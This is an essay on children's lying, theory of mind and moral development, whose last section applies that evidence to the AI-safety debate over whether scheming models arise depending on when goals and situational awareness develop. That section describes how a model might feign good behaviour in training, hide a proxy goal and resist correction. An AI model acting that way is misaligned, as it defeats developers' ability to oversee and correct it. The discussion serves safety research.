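Five-year-olds also seem to do this before they expect it of others. *Being honest won't pay* reports that seven-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, began to predict that other people would lie for the sake of their reputation.

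### The peeking game

Psychologists study lying mostly with a temptation-resistance task, which gives children a chance to break a rule in private and then asks them about it. It usually goes like this:

1. The child plays a guessing game with an experimenter, who includes one round that nobody could guess.
2. The experimenter makes an excuse to leave the room and tells the child not to peek at the answer.
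3. A hidden camera records whether the child peeks.
4. The experimenter comes back and asks whether the child peeked.
5. She may then ask what the child thinks the answer is.

The task measures cheating and lying separately, but only a child who has peeked can lie about it. Many children peek, and Guo reports that some lie about it from about two and a half. By eight, Guo reports, more than 80% of children tend to lie to cover up what they have done. The last question is harder because a child who has denied peeking gives herself away if she names the answer. To avoid this, she has to work out what she would know if she hadn't peeked.

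If lying means making someone believe something false, children with better theory of mind should lie more, or at least better. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, pooled 81 studies of 7,826 children aged two to fourteen and found a correlation of 0.23 between theory of mind and lying. *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (2021) pooled 47 papers with 5,099 participants and found a correlation of 0.17, and one of 0.13 between executive function and lying. Theory of mind therefore accounts for only about 3 to 5% of the variation in lying. Lee and Imuta found the strongest link with keeping up a lie and the weakest with lying spontaneously. This makes sense, because a child can deny something with one word, but to keep the lie consistent, the child has to track what the other person now believes.

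The evidence on whether better theory of mind makes children less honest is mixed. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites a study in which preschoolers with better theory of mind were less likely to cheat, but in other research, children with a basic understanding of who knows what cheated more.

Children's reasons for lying also change with age. Guo gave 217 children aged two and a half to five a chance to cover up a minor rule violation. Those under four deceived the experimenter more often when doing so benefited them, or when it was unclear who would benefit, than when it benefited someone else. Four- and five-year-olds deceived equally often in all three cases.

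### Teaching honest children about minds

In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Ding, Wellman and colleagues taught theory of mind to children who had not yet lied, to test whether understanding minds makes children lie. They needed an experiment because a correlation can't show this.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes a game in which a child hides a sweet under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes are closed. The experimenter then asks where it is and always chooses the cup the child points to, so the child can win the sweet only by pointing to the wrong cup. The researchers selected 42 children of about three who had told the truth all ten times and so lost every sweet.

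Some of the children then had six training sessions about what people know and believe, including a version of the crayon-box task. The others had six sessions on quantities. According to South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015), when the children played the game again, those who had learned about beliefs lied in about six rounds out of ten, and the others in fewer than two. The difference lasted for more than a month.

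This experiment is the clearest causal evidence that children can use their understanding of other minds for ends adults don't want. The children had wanted the sweets from the start and were dismayed to lose them. The training seems to have shown them how to get the sweets, though it wasn't meant to change what they wanted. Still, players win a hiding game by misleading each other, and the experiment didn't test whether the trained children also lied more at home.

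It is also unclear whether the children were unable to lie or just unwilling. Two other findings suggest that unwillingness plays some part. PsyPost's *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission* describes experiments in which children lied less if the experimenter had told them they were allowed to. The researchers found the same effect in a preregistered study. They think children's moral concerns persist even when the usual rules seem not to apply, though hearing the word "lie" may simply have reminded the children that lying is wrong.

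*A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults* (Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues, 2021) reports the other experiment, in which 120 four-year-olds played a similar hiding game. For some children, only one player could win the sticker, while for others, both players won a sticker if the experimenter guessed wrong. The younger four-year-olds were better at misleading her when she would benefit too. The researchers conclude that children use theory of mind more readily to cooperate than to compete. The younger children may also have felt bad about tricking the experimenter out of a sticker.

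Lying and theory of mind may influence each other. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which teaching children to deceive improved their theory of mind. Together with the study by Ding and colleagues, this is stronger evidence of entanglement than any of the evidence about theory of mind and moral judgement, because it comes from training and not just from correlations. But deceiving somebody in a game is a skill, so this doesn't show that theory of mind and moral values are entangled.

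Children can also discover how to deceive without training. Neuroscience News' *Watching Children Learn How to Lie* describes young children who played the game repeatedly over ten days. Some worked it out on the first day, most within a few sessions, and some were still losing at the end. Those with better theory of mind and self-control tended to work it out sooner.

Children may not need to understand false belief in order to lie. Zhao and colleagues tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart. At the first visit, when they were nearly four, the children lied in an average of 4.6 out of ten rounds, although only 10% of them passed the false-belief task. Their scores varied so much that most must have lied either nearly every time or hardly ever. False-belief understanding did not predict later lying. Understanding that people can want different things did predict it,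 but 91% of the children already understood this at the first visit, so the result depends on the roughly nine children who did not.

A child can win the game just by learning that she gets the sticker if she points to the empty cup, even if she has no idea what the experimenter believes.

### Do babies deceive?

Parents report deception in much younger children than most laboratory studies do. In *The early deception survey (EDS)*, Hoicka, Prouten and Matthews (2026) developed a questionnaire about 16 types of deception. They questioned the parents of more than 750 children under four in Britain, the United States, Australia and Canada (University of Bristol, *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception*). They estimated that a quarter of children deceive in at least one of these ways by ten months, half by 16 months and three-quarters by two years.

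Two-year-olds usually deceive in simple ways, such as pretending not to hear that it is time to tidy up, or shaking their heads when asked if they ate the chocolate. Three-year-olds might say that a ghost ate it. They might also tell their parents that a brother hit them, but leave out that they hit him first.

The estimate for babies is probably too high. Parents can see what a baby does but have to guess why, and a baby who ignores an instruction may not have understood it. Asking about 16 types also gives parents 16 chances to make a mistake. Suppose that no ten-month-old ever deceives anybody, but that a parent wrongly answers yes to each question 2% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the share of babies with at least one reported deception is:

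1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

Even this low error rate would produce slightly more than the reported quarter. Real mistakes are probably not independent, because a parent who thinks of a baby as cunning may answer yes to several questions, and that would lower the figure. But a small error rate could still account for much of the result.

The researchers' own checks gave mixed results. Pairs of parents agreed well about their child, but this may be partly because they live with the same child and tell each other stories about it. Parents and nursery staff agreed poorly, though there were only ten such comparisons. Among 85 children, survey scores were unrelated to performance on deception tasks in the laboratory. In her dissertation, Klafka found selective lying in three-year-olds but not in two-year-olds. Laboratory tasks may miss things that children do at home, where they know their parents' habits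 and have more to hide.

Some early deception is plausible anyway, because it needn't require an understanding of false belief. Take a child who has got hold of some chocolate:

- She eats it under the table, because last time her father saw her with chocolate he took it away. She only has to connect being seen with losing the chocolate.
- She hides the wrapper, because he won't know about the chocolate if he doesn't find it. This takes some grasp of ignorance, but not of false belief.
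- She tells him that the dog ate it, and later remembers to blame the dog again. Now she has to keep track of his false belief.

Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether deception before the age of four shows an early theory of mind. In *Small-scale deceit* (1989), Chandler, Fritz and Hala reported that children as young as two and a half used deceptive strategies in a hiding game, and they saw this as evidence that children can understand false beliefs before they are four. But a child at either of the first two steps could use such strategies. Changing her story depending on what the other person already knows would be better evidence. Klafka reports that children do this at four.

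### When nobody is watching

If children have adopted a rule as their own, they should follow it even when they think nobody will find out. In the study by Engelmann and colleagues, children left the star untouched in 96% of turns when watched and 76% when alone. The 20-point gap is a fair estimate of how much the audience mattered. The 76% may overstate how often children acted on their own values, because some may not have wanted the star much, and others may have realised that the experimenter would notice five stickers on a sheet when she had handed out four. Researchers face a similar problem with AI models that reason about their graders.

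A third group of children, who were allowed to take a star, would help settle this. If most of them took one, the children who didn't take one in private were probably following the rule. If only about a quarter of the third group took one, the rule would have made little difference to children who were alone.

The same study suggests that the answer depends on the norm. Children who were alone usually obeyed the rule against taking things but gave away the spare star only 11% of the time. They may have learned that they mustn't steal before learning that they ought to share. Similarly, Kochanska found that very young children complied more willingly with a "don't" than with a "do."

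Following the same children for several years would be more informative than comparing groups. If knowing what others expect helps children take on norms, toddlers who are especially sensitive to an adult's approval should later behave better than other children when alone. If it mainly teaches them to manage appearances, these toddlers should later behave better only when watched. The audience experiments did not follow children long enough to test this. Kochanska found that willing compliance predicted later conduct while grudging compliance did not, which suggests that children's reasons for meeting an expectation matter more than whether they meet it.

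Both kinds of learning probably happen in the same child. A five-year-old can resist taking another child's star when nobody else is in the room, and exaggerate her generosity on a video call the same afternoon. Theory of mind does not determine which she does. The three-year-olds who learned about beliefs used what they learned to win sweets for themselves, while the younger four-year-olds tested by Tsoi and colleagues misled the experimenter more readily when the experimenter would win a sticker too.

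## Can understanding minds, self-concept and moral concern develop separately?

The three-year-olds who learned about beliefs and then lied to win sweets got better at understanding minds without any obvious change in their values. To test whether one ability depends on another, psychologists look for a clearer case, called a dissociation, in which someone plainly has one ability but not the other. The abilities here are theory of mind, self-concept and moral concern, which means caring whether others get hurt or treated unfairly.

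Correlations are a poor test of whether one ability depends on another. Theory of mind and moral judgement could correlate just because both draw on language, and a correlation near zero doesn't rule out dependence. Among licensed drivers, for example, eyesight may have little to do with driving skill, even though driving requires sight. A child who clearly has one ability without the other is evidence against the first depending on the second, whatever the correlation among other children.

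A single dissociation can still mislead, because one test may be harder than the other. Suppose both tests measure the same general ability, *g*. A child passes test A if *g* is above 3 and test B if *g* is above 5. A child with a *g* of 4 then passes A and fails B, although there is only one ability. But no value of *g* would let a child pass B and fail A. If some people reliably pass only A and others reliably pass only B, a pattern called a double dissociation, one ability can't explain both results.

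### Autistic children and plain harm

Many autistic children pass false-belief tasks years later than other children. If condemning harm required understanding false beliefs, these children should also start condemning harm later.

James Blair tested this in 1996 with two groups of autistic children, one that passed false-belief tasks and one that failed them. Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia (2006) report in *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies* that both groups distinguished moral from conventional wrongs. Their own study tested 19 autistic pupils at special schools, who were about 12 on average but had the vocabulary of a typical six-year-old. Only one passed both of two standard false-belief tasks.

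Some of the children heard a story in which Patty hits Sarah for picking the toy bear that Patty wanted, and others heard one in which Patty shares her sweets. The autistic children called the hitting bad and the sharing good, and chose punishments and rewards to match, much as typically developing four- and five-year-olds did. Their moral judgements hardly correlated with their theory of mind (0.06 for how good or bad the act was), but with 19 children, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. Nearly all of them failed at least one false-belief task and still judged the acts sensibly, which is much more informative than the correlation.

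To check whether the children were just reacting to Sarah's tears, the researchers told another story to 17 of the autistic children and 15 typically developing children, mostly aged four. In it, James and Tammy have a cookie each, and James wants both. The teacher says anybody can eat their own cookie, so Tammy eats hers, and James bursts into tears. Neither group condemned Tammy, though both condemned a girl who pulled another girl's hair and made her cry.

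The same experiment gave weaker evidence about conventions. After a teacher allowed both acts, the average verdict in each group was neutral for wearing pyjamas to school and still negative for pulling hair. However, the teacher's permission softened both verdicts by similar amounts, when it should have affected the verdict on pyjamas more. There were only two stories of each kind, and ten of the autistic children heard just one. Other studies support the finding, and *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* describes the distinction between moral and conventional rules as largely intact in autistic children and adults.

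### Accidents are harder

Autistic people differ more from others when they judge accidents. Moran, Young and colleagues (2011), in *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, tested 13 autistic adults with an average IQ of 120, who answered questions about false beliefs as accurately as other adults. They then judged stories, such as one in which somebody in a chemical factory mistakes a poisonous powder for sugar. They judged accidental deaths more harshly than 15 non-autistic adults did, but the two groups did not differ reliably over harmless acts, failed attempts or deliberate harm.

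Moran and colleagues contrast these results with those of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion. The patients had the opposite difficulty with the same stories, judging failed attempts to harm somebody permissible. This is a double dissociation, but between two parts of moral judgement, excusing accidents and condemning attempts.

The study is also weaker evidence for dependence than it may seem. The autistic adults had passed the theory-of-mind test, but the researchers inferred a subtler difficulty with theory of mind from the adults' harsh judgements of accidents. The researchers may be right, because in other research, autistic adults who answered false-belief questions correctly did not look ahead to where a mistaken person was about to go. But if the harsh judgements are the evidence for that difficulty, they can't also show that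 moral judgement depends on theory of mind.

In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, Fadda, Parisi and colleagues (2016) measured theory of mind and moral judgment separately in 30 autistic and 30 non-autistic boys in Italy, aged about 11 on average. In a hard theory-of-mind task, the boys had to work out what one person thinks another person thinks. The boys then compared two girls who used scissors without an adult present. Margherita cut a small hole in her dress while playing, and Lucia cut a big one while making a present for her mother.

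| | Judged by the girls' intentions | Judged by the damage or the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic, passed the belief task | 11 | 4 |
| Non-autistic, failed it | 7 | 8 |
| Autistic, passed it | 2 | 3 |
| Autistic, failed it | 4 | 21 |

Among the boys who failed the belief task, 47% of the non-autistic boys but only 16% of the autistic boys judged by intention. This difference just missed statistical significance, but it suggests that failing the task doesn't fully explain the autistic boys' judgments. Language or general ability could also play a part, since Fadda and colleagues knew the IQs of only the autistic boys. The stories also have the same flaw as Piaget's: neither girl meant to cut her dress, so a boy could reasonably say that both were naughty for using the scissors.

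When the task is simple enough, even young autistic children mostly blame someone who tried to do harm and excuse someone who caused it by accident. So at least part of their difficulty with these judgments seems to come from having to keep track of several facts at once.

### What do these tests measure?

Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, argue that autistic children may pass the simpler moral tests by judging acts by their consequences. Hitting someone causes pain and wearing pyjamas doesn't, so a child could tell the two apart without thinking about anyone's mental state. The story about James counts against the simplest version of this argument, because his tears are a consequence too, but a child might still judge that story correctly by knowing the rule that people can eat their own food.

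In *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non-Autistic Individuals*, Hernández-Conde and Vicente (2025) dispute that autistic people judge more by outcomes than others do. They gave 99 autistic and 99 non-autistic adults the story about the chairman who doesn't care about the environment. Of those who read the harmful version, 91% of the autistic and 94% of the non-autistic participants blamed him. In a similar story about a mayor who makes a city uglier, only 27% of the autistic participants blamed the mayor, compared with 52% of the others. If the autistic participants had judged mainly by outcomes, they should have blamed the mayor more. But the chairman and the mayor both know what will happen, so these stories don't test how people judge mistakes. The groups also differed in language and recruitment, because the autistic participants were native English speakers recruited online,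 while the others were mostly Spanish speakers at universities, reading in English.

People who judge accidents harshly can still care about others, and their harshness may come from a strong reaction to the victim's suffering. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* reports that autistic people without intellectual disability have normal bodily responses to other people's suffering. According to *Emotional descriptions increase accidental harm punishment and its cortico-limbic signatures*, autistic adults punished accidents more severely when the story described the harm in emotional language. Among non-autistic adults, emotional language increased punishment only for deliberate harm.

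A more basic objection is that the tests may underestimate autistic people's theory of mind. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, but researchers count this as a deficit only in the autistic person. He called this the "double empathy problem". Non-autistic people are often poor at judging what autistic people think or feel, which gives his argument some support. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and her colleagues had people pass a story along a chain. Chains of autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, and mixed chains lost more. When the researchers repeated this with over 300 people, mixed chains did no worse, which weakens the idea of a mismatch between the two groups, but the autistic chains again did as well as the others.

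False-belief tasks also depend on language. In the study by Leslie and colleagues, the autistic children's scores on these tasks correlated at 0.50 with their vocabulary, so some of the children may have understood more about beliefs than they could show. If so, their results are weaker evidence that moral concern can exist without theory of mind, though there is still no sign that they lacked moral concern.

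### Understanding people without caring about them

In 2010, Alice Jones, Francesca Happé and their colleagues compared four groups of boys aged 9 to 16, 96 boys in all. One group had psychopathic traits, which in children mainly means showing little guilt or feeling for others. Another group was autistic, a third had conduct problems without psychopathic traits, and a comparison group had none of these. The boys with psychopathic traits could work out what people were thinking as well as the comparison group could, but they reported less concern for victims of aggression. The autistic boys had more trouble working out what people were thinking, but reported as much concern for victims as the comparison group did.

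This one study shows both halves of the double dissociation needed to answer the question. The study's main weakness is that the boys reported their own feelings. A boy who wants to seem tough may say he doesn't care, and another may say what he has learned he ought to say.

It is less clear whether people with psychopathic traits also fail to understand what is morally wrong. Blair reported in 1995 that imprisoned psychopaths did not distinguish moral from conventional wrongs. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues gave prisoners a version of the test that told them how many acts were of each kind, and overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts. People with psychopathic traits may know which acts others consider immoral without being troubled by those acts.

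Bullies are a more ordinary example. In 1999, Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham asked 193 children aged 7 to 10 what characters in stories thought and felt. Children whom classmates identified as ringleaders did better than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims, which challenges the common assumption that bullies are socially clumsy. This makes sense, because a ringleader has to know what will hurt and who will join in. Similarly, Malti and colleagues found that among 312 Swiss children, those whom teachers rated as more aggressive tended to be better at seeing that two people can interpret the same picture differently, and to give weaker moral reasons, though both links were small.

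Other studies, by contrast, link better understanding of minds to less antisocial behavior. *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* (Hao and Liu, 2016) cites studies in which schoolchildren with better theory of mind bullied less. *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* describes a bargaining game in which antisocial teenagers took less account of the other player's intentions. Some aggressive children plan their aggression, while others lash out because they think, often wrongly, that somebody meant to provoke them.

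Hao and Liu tested 204 people in Beijing, aged 8 to 70. Participants explained why characters in stories lied or spoke ironically, and were later asked to help with an extra survey. Among the 45 adolescents, those who understood the characters better tended to offer to answer fewer questions (a correlation of −0.38). Among the children, those who understood certain stories better tended to help more, but the overall score did not reliably predict helping. The researchers calculated 240 correlations, of which about 12 would be significant by chance. Turning down a survey is also poor evidence that someone doesn't care about people. The study fits the idea that people can use theory of mind for either kind or selfish ends, but it adds little to the evidence from Jones and her colleagues.

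### Deaf children who learn to sign late

Deaf children of hearing parents could be a better test than autistic children, because a lack of conversation delays their theory of mind. In 1995 Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave a false-belief task to 26 signing deaf children aged 8 to 13, and only about a third passed. Brenda Schick and her colleagues later tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. Children with deaf parents, who had signed with them from birth, did as well as hearing children, while those with hearing parents were delayed even on tasks that required little language.

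The delay can last into adulthood. Deaf people in Nicaragua began creating a new sign language in the late 1970s, when schools first brought many of them together. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that some of its first users, by then in their twenties, still did badly on a false-belief task. Two years later they had learned more signs for thinking and knowing, and they did better.

A nine-year-old late signer should condemn hitting as firmly as any other child if condemning harm doesn't require understanding false belief. But if excusing mistakes does require it, the same child should blame the boy who threw away the cupcake. There is too little research on deaf children's moral judgement to say whether either prediction is right. Peterson reported in 2016 that teachers rated deaf children of hearing parents as less empathetic than hearing children. That could mean empathy depends on theory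 of mind, or that these children had missed conversations about feelings as well as beliefs. Hearing teachers may also misread deaf children.

Research on how deaf people see themselves has mostly concerned self-esteem. Yael Bat-Chava's 1993 review found that deaf people tended to have higher self-esteem if their parents were deaf or the family signed at home. This suggests that conversation matters for the self-concept, but most children could say whether they value themselves without understanding false belief.

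### Where intentions count for less

Adults who understand minds perfectly well may still give intentions little weight. In 2016 the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett and his colleagues reported how 322 people in ten societies judged stories about theft, physical harm, poisoning and breaking a food taboo. Two of the places were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. The other eight groups live in small-scale societies:

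- the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia
- the Shuar of Ecuador and the Tsimane' of Bolivia
- the Karo Batak of Indonesia and the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea
- the Martu of Australia and the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji

People in every society took intentions into account to some degree, but how much varied widely. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa judged an act much more harshly if it was done on purpose, while on Yasawa this made little difference. The kind of act also mattered. The Hadza and the Himba considered poisoning a water supply about as bad as possible whether or not it was intentional, which is understandable where everyone drinks the same water and carelessness can kill.

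Rita McNamara and her colleagues studied Yasawa more closely in 2019. People there consider it improper to speculate about what others are thinking, and they judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts. But when the researchers prompted them to think about thoughts first, they judged failed attempts more harshly. The islanders could evidently consider intentions when judging others but didn't usually do so.

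Piaget and later researchers found that children in Europe and North America judge people more by their intentions as they get older. This is probably partly because they are learning local norms. A Yasawan ten-year-old who blames somebody for an accident may be learning what the adults around her think, rather than developing more slowly than a child in Boston.

### The self on its own

Ordinary toddlers show that some parts of the self-concept don't require theory of mind. Many recognise themselves in a mirror at 18 months, at least two years before they pass a false-belief task. But this is only a single dissociation, and the mirror test may just be easier than the false-belief task.

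Autistic children show a similar pattern at older ages. In 1984 Donna Spiker and Margaret Ricks found that about two-thirds of 52 autistic children recognised themselves in a mirror, though few seemed embarrassed. In 2009 Sophie Lind and Dermot Bowler used a harder test, like Povinelli's delayed video of the sticker. The autistic children removed the sticker as often as other children of the same age and verbal ability, although they did worse on theory-of-mind tasks. Lind and Bowler warn that a child might pass just by noticing that the child on the screen looks like them, without thinking of themselves as the same person over time.

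There is much less evidence about the moral self. Toddlers feel guilty before they can describe themselves as good or bad, so moral concern can come first. It is harder to show that children can think of themselves as good without caring about others. The four-year-olds who overrated their own sharing aren't evidence of this, because people who care about others also overrate themselves. Jones and her colleagues did not ask the boys with psychopathic traits whether they thought of themselves as good.

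### Usually together, sometimes apart

| Present | Weak or absent | In whom | How firm is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemning plain harm | Understanding of false belief | Three-year-olds; autistic children tested by Blair and by Leslie and colleagues | Firm for three-year-olds; fairly firm for autistic children, whose theory of mind the tests may underestimate |
| Understanding of what others think | Concern for victims | Boys with psychopathic traits; some ringleader bullies | Fairly firm for the boys; mixed for bullies |
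| Understanding of false belief | Excusing accidents | Four- and five-year-olds; autistic adults tested by Moran and colleagues | Firm for the children; disputed for autistic adults |
| Ability to use intentions | Habit of judging by them | Adults on Yasawa | Fairly firm |
| Recognising oneself | Understanding of false belief | Toddlers; autistic children | Firm, but only for recognising one's own body |
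| Guilt and willing obedience | Describing oneself as good or bad | Toddlers | Fairly firm, though toddlers lack the words |
| Seeing oneself as good | Moral concern | Nobody clearly | Weak |
| Excusing harm because of a mistaken belief | Any grasp that the person was mistaken or didn't know | Nobody clearly | No good case |

Theory of mind and moral concern usually develop together, but neither requires the other in its basic form. A child can care about a crying classmate without understanding false belief, and a bully can understand what will hurt a classmate without caring about him. The last row of the table is an exception, and probably always will be, because the moral judgment there depends on theory of mind almost by definition. To excuse the boy because he thought the bag was rubbish, a child has to know that he thought so, or at least that he didn't know about the cupcake.

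Dissociations show that theory of mind, self-concept and moral concern can each exist without the others, but the three could still affect one another in most children. Similarly, a child who never learns to walk can still learn her way around a house, but walking changes how most children explore it.

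## What would the evidence from children change in the argument about scheming AI?

A model is scheming if it behaves well in training to protect unintended goals. According to the ordering argument, the risk of scheming depends on whether the model learns the intended goal before it acquires situational awareness, or working knowledge of what it is and how it is trained. If children acquire values and self-knowledge together, it may be wrong to ask which comes first in models.

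Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In fine-tuning, developers reward it for doing tasks well. In both stages, gradient descent makes many small changes to the model's internal settings, each in whatever direction would have improved its score. Developers choose what to reward, but they don't write the model's goals, so the model may learn a proxy goal, which earned reward in training but differs from the intended one.

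### Goals first or awareness first?

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger set out a detailed version of the argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). One of his examples is an agent that researchers trained to collect a gold coin in a video game. The coin was always at the edge of the screen, so the agent just learned to go right. Developers can fix this by moving the coin. But Hubinger described how a more capable model might keep its proxy goal:

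1. The model picks up proxy goals early on, while also learning how the world works.
2. It learns that it is in training and what its developers want. It now knows more about the intended goal than its own goals reflect.
3. Gradient descent turns a proxy into a long-term goal. A model that wants gold coins for ever has a reason to do whatever its developers reward, so that they keep it and it can collect coins later. Its score improves sharply.
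4. The proxy goal "crystallizes". Any other long-term goal would produce the same good behaviour, so training no longer has anything to correct.

The model would be safe if its goal came to match the intended one before it understood its training, but Hubinger thought this was unlikely for a complex goal. Improving a proxy goal and improving the model's knowledge both bring diminishing gains in score, so he expected training to improve both "in tandem". His version of the ordering argument therefore already includes goals and knowledge developing together, which he gave as a reason to expect scheming.

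Hubinger also described a way the model could come to want whatever its developers want, much as a duckling follows the first thing it sees. The model wouldn't need perfect goals before it becomes aware, but it could fix on the wrong thing, as a duckling does if it sees a person first.

The order matters only if training is path-dependent, meaning that early events affect the final model. Hubinger found evidence on both sides. When researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT several times on the same data, the resulting models sometimes behaved very differently on new tasks. Other networks seem to reach the same simple solution however they start. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards thinking that the path matters little. He still worried about scheming in that case, because many long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, and some of them are very simple.

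In 2023 David Wheaton argued that scheming of this kind had less than a 1% chance of arising by default. He named four properties that a model would need:

- It pursues goals in the outside world.
- Its goals extend beyond the current training episode, which is roughly the period whose results affect its reward.
- It understands the intended goal.
- It has situational awareness.

Wheaton expected the model to understand the intended goal early, because pre-training on text already teaches it about following directions and behaving ethically. Fine-tuning then only has to direct the model towards a concept it already has. He thought gradient descent would favour the intended goal as long as training included cases where a proxy gives the wrong answer.

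Wheaton also considered what would happen if some of these properties appeared together, and his answer depended on which ones. He thought scheming was unlikely if the model started to pursue goals at about the same time as it came to understand the intended goal. But he thought scheming was most likely if long-term goals and situational awareness appeared before the model understood the intended goal, or at about the same time.

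One reader objected that a model could represent the intended goal perfectly in its picture of the world while something else guided its choices. This can happen in people. The five-year-olds who exaggerated how many stickers they had donated knew that others valued generosity, but had kept the stickers anyway. Wheaton answers that training would connect the model's understanding to its choices. That may be right, but it is a claim about gradient descent and doesn't follow from the order alone.

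In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) considered how a model might acquire a long-term goal either before or after it understands its situation. Suppose developers train a model to collect gold coins. Before it has situational awareness, it might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, because this earns the same reward as wanting coins in the current episode. Once it understands its situation, it realises that it will get more coins if it survives training with its goal intact. Alternatively, a model trained to do science might understand its training first, and only later come to want to understand as much of the universe as it can. It could then start to scheme to achieve that goal.

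The order matters to Carlsmith because it affects whether developers can correct the goal. Before the coin-collector has situational awareness, developers can offer it fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and train it not to accept. Afterwards, it may refuse the offer only to hide its goal. Carlsmith adds that developers may not think of every bad goal to test for, and may not know when the model becomes aware. A model pre-trained on a lot of text about machine learning may be close to situational awareness before fine-tuning starts.

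Hubinger's later essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), makes that last point more important. He had come to think that pre-training alone was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, and lowered his estimate of the chance of a catastrophe arising this way from 5–10% to 1–5%. He was most worried about rewarding models for long tasks such as running a company, which he thought developers had barely begun to do. If he is right, a model will probably know both what its developers want and that it is a model before it has long-term goals of its own. Wheaton would find it reassuring that the model already knew what its developers wanted, but for Carlsmith, its already knowing that it was a model would mean that developers had lost their best opportunity to correct it.

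### The objection from child development

Nobody seems to have published an objection to the ordering argument based on how children develop, so this is a reconstruction:

1. In children, moral values develop during the same years as the self-concept and the knowledge of what other people expect.
2. Each of these changes how the others develop.
3. Training a model resembles childhood in whatever respects produce this pattern.
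4. So a model's goals and situational awareness also develop together and change each other.
5. If two things develop in this way, it makes no sense to ask which comes first.
6. So the ordering argument depends on a question that has no answer.

The nearest published idea is the proposal in *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin et al., 2025) to bring up a model much like a child, so that it acquires values along with knowledge and a sense of self. Aydin and colleagues would rewrite the model's training text as first-person experience and present it in a planned order. But they don't claim that the question of order is meaningless.

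### What in a child corresponds to situational awareness?

The objection works only if it compares the right things. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe situational awareness as a matter of degree. A model with a lot of it can use knowledge of how people will respond to its behaviour, and especially of what its supervisors want. It also knows that it is a machine-learning system, what methods and data people probably used to train it, and how they might use other copies of it. Some of this has a counterpart in children and some doesn't:

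| In a child | In a model | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral values | Goals | Loose, because a goal can be anything, such as collecting gold coins |
| Knowing what other people expect | Knowing what supervisors want | Close |
| Noticing that somebody is watching | Recognising a test | Fairly close |
| Self-concept | Knowing that it is a model | Loose, because the two contain very different facts |
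| Very little | Knowing how training changes it | Poor |

Situational awareness also requires a model to apply general knowledge to itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) distinguishes a model that knows how people test language models from one that can tell whether it is being tested now and act accordingly. The three-year-old who saw herself on a screen and asked why Jennifer was wearing her shirt failed at a similar step. She could describe the girl on the screen but didn't apply the description to herself.

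The last row of the table matters most for scheming. A four-year-old's self-concept probably includes little about how praise and punishment change what she wants. She may pretend to like sharing so that people think well of her. To scheme, she would have to pretend so that her parents stop trying to teach her to share and she can go on not wanting to share. The experiments on children's deception didn't test for anything like this. They showed that children deceive to win sweets, to hide that they broke a rule or to look generous.

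Evidence from children is therefore most relevant to models that please their supervisors without sharing their aims. It is much less relevant to the models the ordering argument is about, which behave well to stop training from changing their goals.

### Which premises does the evidence support?

The evidence supports the first premise, but only for broad categories. There is no clear answer to whether values or self-knowledge comes first, but a particular value and a particular piece of self-knowledge often develop in a clear order. Toddlers, for example, willingly obey a "don't" before most of them recognise themselves in a mirror.

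The second premise has less support. The experiments with "helpers" showed only short-term effects, and researchers haven't shown that self-concept and moral values shape each other over years. The best evidence for influence in both directions concerns theory of mind and lying, neither of which is a moral value.

The third premise is about how models learn, so evidence about children can't support it. Researchers disagree over whether gradient descent resembles a child's learning at all. Only measurements on models can show whether a model's goals and self-knowledge are linked.

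The fifth premise is false even if the others are true. Two things can develop gradually and influence each other, and one can still reach an important level first. For example, a girl's reading and vocabulary improve each other for years, but she still either could or couldn't read a medicine label before she knew what "poison" meant. The ordering argument requires only this kind of order. Developers want to know whether the model's goal becomes good enough before the model knows enough to hide a bad one.

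### Why a head start could still matter

Somebody defending the ordering argument can therefore accept that goals and situational awareness develop together, and reply that an early lead still matters. A simple model of training shows how. Write *d* for the gap between the model's goal and the intended goal, and *s* for its situational awareness, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Suppose that each round of corrective training halves the gap if the model has no awareness, and does less as awareness grows:

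new *d* = *d* × [1 − 0.5 × (1 − *s*)]

If *s* rises from 0 to 1 by a quarter each round, about 21% of the original gap is left when correction stops working. If the model has two extra rounds of training before its awareness starts to rise, only about 5% is left. If *s* starts at 0.5, as it might after pre-training, about 66% is left. In all three cases the goal is still improving while awareness grows, but a lead of two rounds makes a large difference to how much of the gap remains.

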